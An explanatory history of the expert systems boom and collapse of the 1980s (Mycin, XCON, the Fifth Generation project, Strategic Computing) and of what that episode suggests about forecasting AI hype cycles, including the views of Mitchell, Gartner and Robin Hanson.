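# The expert systems boom and bust as a case study for AI hype cycles and forecasting

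## How expert systems worked and why they attracted investment, 1965–1986

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules its builders obtained from human specialists. A group at Stanford University began this work in about 1965. Companies and governments invested large sums in it in the early 1980s, and the market collapsed at the end of that decade. People still study the episode for clues to how the present enthusiasm for AI might end. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compared it with the boom in large language models, the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that underlie systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

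### Rules and the engine that applies them

An ordinary program mixes knowledge of a field with the instructions for using that knowledge. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of tax law but would need recoding before it could give tax advice. An expert system stores the knowledge separately, as a list of if–then rules. Another component, the inference engine, applies the rules to a case but contains no knowledge of the field.

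The example below uses three rules to show how the engine works. The rules simplify real constraints on a VAX, a computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott (1980) described these constraints in *R1* after questioning the company's specialists. Disk drives and "master" tape drives connect to the processor through a storage adaptor, and each "slave" tape drive connects through a master.

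1. If there are more than seven slave drives for each master, convert one slave into a master.
2. If there are more than eight disk drives and masters for each storage adaptor, add a storage adaptor.
3. If there are more than three adaptors of all kinds and no expansion cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.

A customer orders seven disk drives, one master, eight slaves, one storage adaptor and two adaptors for other equipment. The engine compares these facts with every rule, and only rule 1 matches, because eight slaves depend on one master. The engine converts a slave into a master, which leaves two masters and seven slaves. The seven disk drives and two masters now make nine devices sharing one storage adaptor, so rule 2 matches and the engine adds a second. That brings the total to four adaptors, so rule 3 matches and the engine adds a cabinet. On the next pass no rule matches and the run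 ends. The original order broke only rule 1. The other two faults resulted from the first repair, and nobody had to program the sequence of repairs in advance.

Suppose DEC then releases a disk drive that can't share a storage adaptor with other drives. A customer orders the new drive along with five ordinary drives and a single storage adaptor. The engine counts six disk drives, no rule matches, and the program prints a plan for a machine that will not work. The printout looks normal because the engine stops whenever no rule matches, whether the job is complete or a rule is missing. This is an example of brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail on cases at or beyond the edge of its rules. To fix the program, someone who understands the new drive has to explain it to someone who understands the rules, who must then write a fourth rule and check that the count in rule 2 still makes sense.

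### From Dendral to an empty shell

Early AI researchers had looked for general methods of reasoning, but by the 1970s many had concluded that a program needed a great deal of knowledge to reason usefully. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group, applied this idea to practical problems. He set out to automate the work of particular experts, at first scientists and doctors, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Dendral, which Feigenbaum developed with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, took a compound's formula and its mass spectrometry data and proposed a molecular structure. Its builders wrote the chemistry directly into program code, which Bobrow and colleagues considered practical because the knowledge was fairly static.

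Mycin, a later Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, stored its knowledge as separate rules. The University of Calgary's *Knowledge Based Systems* reprints one: if the patient has a primary infection of the bloodstream, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is bacteroides. Mycin's engine worked in the opposite direction from the example above. It started from the question of which organism was responsible, searched for rules that could settle it, and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required.

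The same Calgary material includes a session in which Mycin got a case wrong. It named two bacteria, and the doctor rejected one of them, a pseudomonas. An auxiliary program, Teiresias, traced the error. The rule that had produced the pseudomonas applied only when the organism's broader family was unknown, and the doctor thought Mycin should have been able to identify the family. The existing rules were all sound, but none had identified the family for this patient, so Teiresias prompted the doctor to supply the missing rule. Mycin could not work out that rule itself. As Bobrow and colleagues pointed out, it linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

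Mycin's engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could remove the medical rules and keep the rest, which they called Emycin. It was the model for what the industry later sold as shells, expert systems without rules, to which buyers added their own. A new kind of specialist, the knowledge engineer, wrote these rules by interviewing experts, turning their answers into draft rules, and running the rules on test cases. Whenever a chain of rules led to a wrong answer, the knowledge engineer went back to the expert.

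Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules would make an expert system perform as well as a high-functioning professional. Much of the commercial case depended on this number. If the engine was reusable and the rules numbered only in the hundreds, automating each additional profession would take some months of interviews. Research budgets had been small until then. Feigenbaum's group, the Stanford University Heuristic Programming Project, requested $650,000 over two years when it proposed to continue its contract from July 1976.

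### XCON

Investors wanted to see the method work outside a university, and DEC provided the example. The company let customers choose from a large range of components, so most of its machines were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780 typically included about 90 of the 420 components the machine supported. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and wrote the assembly instructions. They had become a bottleneck, and three attempts to automate their work with conventional software had failed.

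In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a rule-based prototype, as he recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981). The prototype had about 250 rules, took three person-months to build, and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to DEC's specialists, who pointed out mistakes, and each conversation produced several new rules. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. Handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could apparently say what they knew only when they saw the program get something wrong. On two subtasks, they mistakenly swore that they had already told McDermott everything.

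Histories often say that this first version, R1, had 480 rules. McDermott's shorter *R1* paper (1980) gives the full count as 772, of which 480 dealt with configuration and the rest held more general knowledge needed to use them. In a formal test in autumn 1979, six specialists examined R1's plans for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. DEC began using the program in January 1980 and later called it XCON.

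XCON did worse in regular use than it had in the test. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but between May and December 1980 the people supervising it in the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports were false alarms and others came from bad input or wrong component data, but many exposed incorrect or incomplete rules. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

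By 1986 XCON had grown to about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, according to Bobrow and colleagues, who estimated that the further development took over 50 person-years. Some of the growth came from new machines and new duties such as planning the floor layout, but nearly half of the roughly 2,500 added rules refined what the program already did. This bears on Feigenbaum's number, because a few hundred rules were enough to impress a panel of specialists on 50 orders, but a system that a factory could depend on took several times as many.

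XCON still saved DEC money. Customers paid for their machines only once they were running, so a wrongly configured order delayed DEC's income. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave a figure of $25 million for XCON. The figures may differ because DEC's includes the second system or because they cover different years. Either amount was large compared with the cost of building XCON.

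It was less clear how far other companies could expect the same results. Configuring a VAX is unusual in that a program with enough knowledge can nearly always tell which move is right at each step, and it seldom has to undo one. McDermott also thought the choice of machine was lucky. He and DEC had almost started with the older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. If they had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

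### Who paid, and why

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. In *R1 And Beyond*, Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, dated the wider interest to around 1982, when XCON's success, several academic systems and news from Japan reached the popular press together. IBM, General Electric, General Motors and Texas Instruments all built systems for internal use because experts were scarce and expensive, and a rule base could be copied. The oil services company Schlumberger, for example, had a program that interpreted measurements of the tilt of rock layers in a borehole, work that otherwise needed a trained analyst.

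Start-ups such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group sold these companies shells and consulting. The researchers often founded the start-ups themselves. McDermott founded Carnegie Group, and Feigenbaum cofounded three companies. Peter Hart, who left research to start an expert systems firm in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to form every week. According to Senator, estimates of total investment are typically about $1 billion for 1985 alone.

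Expert systems also created a market for specialized hardware. Most of them ran in Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time, which was slow on ordinary computers. When DEC moved XCON from a large PDP-10 to a VAX in August 1980, the average order took about 15 minutes of processor time. Schlumberger found its first borehole program too slow to be useful and rebuilt it on a Xerox workstation designed for Lisp. Texas Instruments and two offshoots of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, also sold expensive workstations of this kind, known as Lisp machines. These ran Lisp faster and came with programming tools that ordinary computers lacked.

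Governments began investing because of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would process knowledge instead of data. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, visited the project and described it in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), published in Reason. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had borrowed about 40 engineers and scientists, all under 35, from the leading Japanese computer companies for three years each. They were to design parallel computers and program them in Prolog, a language based on formal logic. McCarthy had little doubt that they could build the machines. The project's larger aims included common sense reasoning, but when he asked who was working on it, he was told that "no-one" was.

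Feigenbaum used this modest group to argue for American public funding. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would fall behind without an organised national effort. Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had a commercial interest, having cofounded companies that sold such systems, but people without that stake were worried too. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a May 1984 newspaper article, reported that the Western computing establishment had dropped its early scepticism. It also reported that the book quoted Gordon Bell, the architect of DEC's PDP-11, as alarmed.

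The campaign worked. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it justified to Congress by promising military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the initiative assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and lacked only faster hardware. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. American companies pooled research in a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge. He expected it to take about 2,000 person-years.

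### What the promoters promised

The promises of the period were of two kinds, which are easily confused in hindsight. Those about narrow commercial systems were mostly specific, and some were cautious. *Seeds of AI*, a booklet from March 1980, said that most expert systems were still immature and that some would move into real use within a few years. McDermott promised a program that would configure at least 75% of DEC's orders correctly by the end of September 1979, and delivered it a day and a half early. In September 1986, when the boom was well advanced, Bobrow and colleagues advised companies to pick routine problems that would take an expert an hour or two, and to avoid anything that depended on common sense, ordinary English or an understanding of human intentions.

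The other promises concerned machines with something like general intelligence. The jacket of *The Fifth Generation* described computers that would reason, make judgments and understand speech. In the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined a robot companion that would listen to an old person's stories without tiring of them, and wrote that the burden of producing the world's future knowledge "will be transferred from human heads to machine artifacts". They presented expert systems as the first stage of the same revolution, though they did not claim that a few hundred rules would achieve general intelligence. Systems like XCON made these larger promises easier to believe.

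Two prominent computer scientists objected to the book at once. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books in October 1983, recalled that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced machines that think, learn and create, and had expected them to match the range of the human mind in the "visible future". He thought the ambition as absurd in 1983 as it had been then. McCarthy believed in the long-term goal and accepted that expert systems had begun to produce results "that companies will pay money for", but in Reason he objected to the timetable. He argued that common sense required fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule, and that a plan modelled on the Apollo programme would cut off research that did not fit it before anyone could tell which research would matter. He also complained that the hope of quick applications was already drawing too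 many students away from basic research.

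## The collapse of the market and the explanations for it, 1984–1995

Some AI researchers themselves worried that the boom would end badly. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on the question. (John McDermott, who built XCON, was one of the speakers.) The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opens with Drew McDermott's worst case for the next five years. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its vehicles won't drive. The Fifth Generation project achieves nothing, and the Japanese government leaves computing. Every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this prospect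 an "AI winter", a play on nuclear winter, and the term now covers any period of reduced AI funding and interest.

Drew McDermott did not expect it to happen, "nor even a milder version of it". The other speakers disagreed about what might set it off. Roger Schank, also of Yale, most feared disappointed corporations. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two, and when those groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among hardware and expert system companies but thought government funding would hold steady or grow. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would do much harm. He argued that customers who had expected too much would learn better and would keep paying as long as a fair share of systems proved useful. Someone in the audience then asked for examples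 of successful systems other than XCON. He named several, but he did not know how much the ones outside DEC were used or what they saved.

### The worst case and the outcome

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described it. Some parts of McDermott's description fit better than others.

The prediction about Strategic Computing was nearly right. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders quietly let the initiative lapse as they moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work. They did so partly because of disappointing results and partly because budget cuts under President Reagan had forced the agency to scale back. Speech recognition had gone well, and the vehicle research DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work. The Fifth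 Generation project ran for its planned ten years, to 1992. It built parallel computers, as John McCarthy had expected, but not machines with common sense. The Japanese government continued to fund computer research.

Most of the start-ups failed or changed their business. Several had closed by the end of 1988, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon. Brian Gaines of the University of Calgary later looked up the companies on an old list of more than 60 expert system products. He reported in *Knowledge Science and Technology* (2000) that most no longer existed and that the survivors had generally moved into electronic commerce. Teknowledge was still in business with about 50 employees, though its revenue had barely kept pace with inflation. Gensym, founded in 1986, was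 doing better, with revenue of $36 million from AI-related products and services.

Texas Instruments had retreated by early 1990. It was earning far more from consulting than from selling expert system tools, and instructors who had once taught its shell were teaching a competitor's. IBM and DEC were still expanding their efforts, and Cutter Information Corp. expected both to become more important. But in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), the management researcher Grandon Gill reported that major companies had reduced or ended their commitment by the middle of the decade.

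The predictions about money and names are harder to judge. DARPA's change of direction hurt American AI research, but *Communications of the ACM* notes that funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI also kept its place in universities. In 1991 the main American computing societies issued a model curriculum that made it one of ten subjects for every computer science student. Harmon predicted in 1990 that the term "knowledge-based systems" would replace "expert systems" within the year, and he considered renaming his newsletter. IntelliCorp turned from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a general method of organising software. A former investment banker, recalling the period in the blog post *AI memories*, thinks that suited its product better anyway. Researchers who worked on neural networks called their field machine learning or pattern recognition.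 Haigh explains that "AI" had come to mean rule-based methods, so they may not have been avoiding the term because it was discredited.

### Forecasts of the market

The market research firm INPUT (1985) quoted Ada Lovelace's remark that people tend first to overrate and then to undervalue a new invention, and predicted that expert systems would go through the same cycle. The prediction held up well, but INPUT could not tell how far the cycle had already gone, which investors would have needed to know.

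Forecasters who gave numbers did worse. Gill wrote that a market predicted to be $4 billion had turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. He may have meant a forecast like the 1985 one that Gaines reprints. It divides the expected AI market as follows, apparently in millions of dollars.

| Market area | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| AI computers | 970 | 1,570 |
| Visual recognition | 500 | 840 |
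| Expert systems | 385 | 810 |
| Natural language | 320 | 650 |
| Voice recognition | 140 | 270 |
| AI languages | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 2,380 | 4,245 |

Expert systems make up less than a fifth of the total for 1990, and the largest item is hardware. Some histories describe an industry worth billions of dollars by 1988 because they also count everything sold as AI, including vision systems and robots. A reader can easily mistake this figure for sales of expert systems.

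Harmon's newsletter estimated that American companies selling expert system tools took in about $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989, including their consulting. The 1985 forecast for expert systems in 1989 was $570 million. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Harmon left out at least $20 million of consulting by general software houses. Another research firm, Ovum, also arrived at totals about twice his. Even so, revenue was probably between a fifth and a half of the forecast. That shortfall is large, but smaller than the tenfold one Gill describes for the $4 billion market.

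Harmon's figures also show tool revenue growing by about a fifth in 1989, after the worst of the vendor failures. He took this as a sign of recovery and told readers in early 1990 that "the AI winter is over". His forecasting record gave some reason for caution. He had made 11 predictions for 1989 and judged eight correct, but these mostly concerned which products would attract attention. His sales projections had been too high in four of five product categories. For example, he had expected vendors to sell 400 mainframe tools, but they sold about 237.

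The Butler Cox Foundation, a London research service for large companies, published two reports that show how a careful forecaster could come to share the boom's optimism. *Expert Systems* (1983) listed 41 systems and concluded that only XCON had made a genuine commercial impact. It estimated that a typical system would cost $1 million or more, warned that maintaining a large set of rules would be as hard as writing it, and predicted that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years. It advised most members to build nothing beyond small experiments.

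Four years later, in *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), the foundation noted that this forecast had been correct, but it reversed its advice. It expected expert systems to become a key technology in several industries by 1990, and urged members to adopt them before their competitors did. It cited a New Scientist headline from December 1986, "Expert systems: the bubble bursts", and reported that the head of Britain's Alvey programme had lowered his market prediction for 1990. But it still recommended adoption because prices had fallen and many more companies were trying the technology.

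The Butler Cox Foundation's survey supported its optimistic forecast less than it thought. Of 104 member organisations, 13% had a system in operation and 62% had one in development or on trial. The forecast assumed that most of the trials would turn into working systems and that these would last. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, but two companies accounted for 3,500 of them. In 1987 the foundation correctly predicted that expert systems would run on ordinary computers and that the difficulty of acquiring and maintaining rules would outlast the technology's other limitations.

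### How long the systems lasted

The best evidence on what happened to working systems comes from Gill's survey. He started from a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, traced many of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Because the catalogue predates the collapse, it includes systems that nobody would have written about later. However, systems still in use may have been easier to trace, so the true share of survivors may have been lower. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how many conventional programs of the same age were still running.

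Gill found that companies abandoned expert systems mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. The abandoned systems had generally not failed on technical or economic grounds.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more positive. It draws on published papers describing 440 systems in use and concludes that expert systems had become indispensable to effective management. Such a survey favours successes. Developers write papers about systems that work, usually soon after installing them, and seldom publish a second paper when the company stops using the system. Many companies published nothing. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated an earlier survey of British companies, but had to abandon a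 quantitative analysis because so many projects were confidential. The published papers show that expert systems worked in many kinds of business, but not how many of the 440 systems were still working five years later.

*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes eight systems that Nokia's research centre built between 1986 and 1990. The researchers chose the most influential and widely used systems, and had worked on them personally, so the sample favours successes. Even these systems often survived by dropping their expert knowledge. One helped engineers design radio circuits for mobile phones. The team easily built a prototype containing engineers' design rules, but struggled to keep the rules up to date. The part still in use more than a decade later was the graphical interface, which programmers had rewritten for ordinary Windows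 computers.

### Competing explanations

Cheap general-purpose computers explain the fall of the Lisp machine makers. In 1983 a Xerox workstation for Lisp cost between $45,000 and $180,000. By 1987 a company could buy a usable shell for a few hundred dollars and run it on a microcomputer, and only 6% of organisations in a Butler Cox Foundation survey had installed specialised hardware. Some organisations used Lisp machines only for prototypes. Singapore's port authority built the prototype of a ship-loading system on one, but planned to run the finished system on Sun workstations connected to its IBM mainframe. By early 1990 Harmon estimated that Lisp workstations made up about a fifth of the hardware used for expert systems, and thought that customers had bought most of them before 1989.

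Cheaper hardware can account for the losses of Symbolics and its competitors, and for some of the gap between the $4 billion forecast and actual sales, but not for the systems that Gill found abandoned. It made expert systems less expensive to build and run, so it should have helped the companies that used them.

The loss of military funding explains even less of the commercial failure. Defence and other government agencies accounted for about a quarter of expert system use in Harmon's small sample, so DARPA's retreat removed a source of support for vendors as well as researchers. But manufacturers and financial companies paid for their own systems, and most of the systems in the 1987 catalogue needed no DARPA money to keep running. DARPA also pulled back partly because results were disappointing, so its retreat was as much a consequence of the technology's problems as a cause.

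The remaining explanations are the cost of maintaining rules, which Haigh favours, and failures of management. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Few other companies could afford anything similar, particularly after a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Companies had bought expert systems to depend less on scarce experts, but then had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain them. Gill instead attributes disuse mainly to managerial problems.

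The managerial and technical explanations overlap more than they seem to. Two of Gill's managerial causes, losing the developers and mishandling the move to maintenance, do the most damage when a program needs constant attention from people who understand its rules. A payroll program also needs maintenance, but a company can find another payroll programmer. As XCON showed, a system still needs repairs after it goes into service. A manager who failed to budget for them made a managerial mistake by misjudging a technical property of the system.

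The Nokia cases contain examples of both kinds of failure. A program for designing cables never got beyond limited, mostly experimental use because its rules could not produce enough of the structures that customers wanted, a clear example of brittleness. A program for configuring telephone exchanges handled several hundred deliveries, and Nokia retired it only when the fixed-line exchange business shrank. Nurminen and colleagues also summarise a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them small and built by one person. The study found that success depended on the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developer, among other factors. It found no evidence that managerial support had an effect, perhaps because small programs maintained by their own authors need less from management.

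Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Many people at first thought both technologies impractical. Academic and industrial laboratories then built impressive prototypes, start-ups with close university connections sold the software, and the leading researchers won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. Academic founders, early scepticism and an unproven product therefore can't by themselves explain why expert systems failed.

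Haigh attributes the difference to the skills customers needed, since most companies struggled to develop the expertise to use expert system software effectively. The contents of the two products probably mattered too. A company fills a database during normal business, as clerks record orders and payments, but to fill a shell it has to take a specialist away from other work for repeated interviews, and do so again whenever the specialist's field changes. This is a single comparison, and the technologies differed in other ways, but it fits the evidence from DEC and Nokia. Most plausibly, expert systems often worked, but maintaining them took more skilled labour than most buyers had planned for or were willing to provide.

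### What survived inside ordinary software

Expert systems lasted where the rules covered a stable task and someone maintained them. Gaines describes one, built with Gensym's shell, that monitored fermentation tanks at a plant of the drug company Eli Lilly. The system, which colleagues called "Phil in a box", reproduced the judgments of an employee named Phil. It saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. Phil took early retirement in 1993, and engineers at the company were still writing about the system's success in 2000.

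More of the technology survived under other names. Gaines credits the AI pioneer Donald Michie with observing that people stop regarding a technique as artificial intelligence once they understand how it works, which Gaines considers a sign of success. Gaines had reason to prefer that reading, because he had helped found a series of research workshops on acquiring knowledge for expert systems, but his examples are concrete. Neuron Data, which had sold one of the leading shells, became Blaze Software and used the same tools to manage "business rules". These are company policies, such as who qualifies for a discount, stored separately from the rest of a program's code so that staff can change them easily.

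Business rules keep the central design of an expert system but avoid much of the work that made such systems expensive, because a company already knows its own policies and often has them in writing. When a policy changes, a manager can change the rule without interviewing a specialist.

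## The collapse as a guide to forecasting deep learning, 1990s–2022

Some researchers described the market's collapse as part of a recurring cycle while it was still under way. In *AI*, a March column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote that expert systems had recently entered "the bust side" of their boom. He blamed the systems' brittleness and placed the episode in a series that began in 1949, when Edmund Berkeley considered machines that could do 500 multiplications a second and imagined automatic stenographers, translators and psychiatrists.

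Brooks also named the next fashion, neural networks, which learn a task by trial and error instead of following rules a person has written. Start-ups were writing business plans for them. Researchers had been enthusiastic about neural networks once before, in the early 1960s. Brooks expected faster computers to bring some successes this time, but far fewer than the new enthusiasts hoped.

Brooks was right for about twenty years. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1996 neural networks could read handwritten digits well enough for a manufacturer to build them into cheque-reading machines, but that they stayed marginal until the 2010s. Then deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, took over most of AI. When Brooks republished his column 37 years later, he conceded that some of the predictions he had cited as hype had come true. Machines now transcribe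 and translate, and people ask neural networks in English to write programs. He still thought the predictions had been unwarranted at the time, because fulfilling them took decades of research and networks more than a billion times larger. That is a fair defence, but in 1988 neural networks had failed once and were about to disappoint again, and forecasters could not have told from the pattern of booms and busts that neural networks would return on a far larger scale while expert systems would not.

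### Explaining the winter in order to prevent the next one

*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008) asked whether AI was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises the three causes Hendler gave for the winter of the 1980s. First, the American government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, and the effects appeared five to ten years later as approved projects ran out. Second, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. Third, cheap hardware had upset the balance of power within research.

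The point about hardware fits the fate of the Lisp machine makers. The funding explanation fits less well, because with the lag Hendler described, cuts made around 1973 would have taken effect between 1978 and 1983, when funding was plentiful. Even a specialist like Hendler could not easily tell which part of the cycle the field was in, since he warned of another winter when, by some measures, the last one had not ended. Mentions of AI in English-language books were still falling in 2010, to less than a third of their peak, according to Communications of the ACM, although attendance at AI conferences had been recovering since about 1999.

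Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traced the cycle to mistakes in how people think about intelligence. She described four:

- People treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that what is hard for humans, such as chess, must be harder for machines than what humans do without effort, such as walking through a crowd.
- They use words like "learn" and "understand" for programs and are then misled by them.
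- They assume that intelligence can exist apart from a body.

In her account, expert systems failed because specialists relied on common sense they were not aware of and so never put into the rules. She argued that deep learning was brittle too, because networks often find shortcuts, statistical patterns that give correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons. She concluded that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue".

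The four mistakes Mitchell identifies explain why people overestimate how close human-level AI is. They explain less about why companies stopped using programs that worked, which had more to do with the cost of maintaining rules. They also can't show whether a particular advance is real. The year before ChatGPT appeared, she listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected.

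### The hype cycle

In 1995, the consultancy Gartner turned the idea of a recurring cycle into a diagram called the hype cycle. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains that it combines two curves. One shows expectations, which rise as excitement spreads and fall when people run into the technology's limits. The other shows the technology's maturity, which increases slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Because expectations peak long before the technology matures, the combined curve rises, drops and rises again. Gartner divides it into an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity.

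Expert systems fit the first three stages well, with XCON as the trigger. Whether they fit the last two depends on whether business rules count as expert systems. This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. The model also has no fixed timescale. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen write that researchers have described only in outline how the two curves interact, so companies and investors can get little guidance from the literature on when to enter or leave a market.

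A technology can also go through the hype cycle more than once. In 1996 a specialist in software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, warned that businesses that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later the same specialist coauthored an article admitting that expectations had been too high. By the end of 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was predicting that agents would take over the logic of business software. A forecaster in 1999 could have correctly placed agents in the trough of the cycle, but that would not have helped predict when they would return or in what form.

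Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also combined 16 published illustrations of AI's summers and winters into a single curve. They rescaled each one so that its highest point became +10 and its lowest −10, which gives every illustration a large boom and a large bust, however mild the real swings were. The combined curve shows how people describe AI's history, but it is poor evidence that the field really moves in cycles.

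### Hanson's outside view

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1984 to 1993, through both the boom and the bust, made the best-known attempt to turn this history into a forecast. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he argued mainly from economics. He compared deep learning to a technology that improves only the largest pipes. It makes for dramatic demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. Similarly, he wrote, most of the value of predicting from data came from applying simple methods to small datasets, and most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning needed only basic statistics on cleaned-up data. He thought these firms were following fashion when they used expensive methods where cheap ones worked better.

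Hanson then considered a well-known 2013 estimate that computers might threaten 47% of American jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. He argued that if deep learning were the start of a change that large, the firms applying it should already be succeeding at an astonishing rate across many industries. Instead, he was hearing that most attempts produced less value than the old methods. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the economy in two decades.

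He did not say how soon, but in a separate Overcoming Bias post, *AI Boom Bet Offers*, he put a date on a related claim. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the American economy in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that the share would not rise above 5% by 2025. Nobody had accepted the bet when he wrote. The bet tests whether AI would transform the economy. Investment in AI could grow enormously without tripling that share, so Hanson could win the bet and still be wrong about the bust.

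By 2019 Hanson was relying more openly on the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the present one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people in each earlier boom had pointed to impressive demonstrations, just as people were now pointing to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He had based this on a 2012 calculation that used AI researchers' own estimates of how far their specialities had progressed. For instance, a hypothetical speciality that had covered a tenth of the distance to human level in 20 years would need another 180 at the same pace.

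Many AI researchers gave shorter estimates, typically 40 or 50 years, but Hanson distrusted them. In one survey, the estimated time until most people would lose their jobs to machines was about twice as long as the estimated time until computers would be able to do nearly everything. He thought people became overconfident whenever they considered a distant event in the abstract.

His argument also depended on what he called lumpiness. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it will come from one unpredictable breakthrough, it has about a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which would be enough to worry about. If it requires thousands of small advances, it will arrive close to the average date and almost certainly not soon. Hanson thought the second picture was much closer to the truth. The most cited research papers receive a small share of all citations, and the speed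 and efficiency of the best locomotives improved in mostly small steps. He admitted that AlphaGo was a larger step than usual, but said it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

Lumpiness affects how far the arrival date might vary, but doesn't determine the average. Hanson based his estimate of a century on past rates of progress, so it would fail if the pace increased or if one method worked across many specialities. He did not expect that, because he thought intelligence consisted of many tools, none of them fully general. He said evidence of a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The abilities of AI systems in 2026 make a century look much too long. His forecast of a bust is harder to judge because it had no date. By 2022, six years after he wrote "soon", no bust had come, and the release of ChatGPT that November started a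 larger boom.

Hanson's reference class was also loosely defined. In the interview he listed earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, but left out the 1980s, when he himself joined the field. He was speaking off the cuff and may have misdated the expert systems boom, but a base rate estimate depends on which booms are counted.

Hanson's later remarks clarified his position more than they changed it. In December 2019 a blogger reported that he had predicted a 20% fall in DeepMind's staff within a year. In the comments on a copy of that post, *Another AI Winter*, Hanson replied that he had only suggested the question for other people to forecast, so it counts neither for nor against him. When the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that software emulating a human brain was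 slightly more likely than AI based on large language models to reach human level first.

### A forecast with probabilities

The blogger was Peter McCluskey, an investor who partly agreed with Hanson. In *Another AI Winter?* (Bayesian Investor, 2019), he gave a 10% chance that AI as a whole would clearly decline over "the next 5 years or so", a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous because some areas would go bust while others grew.

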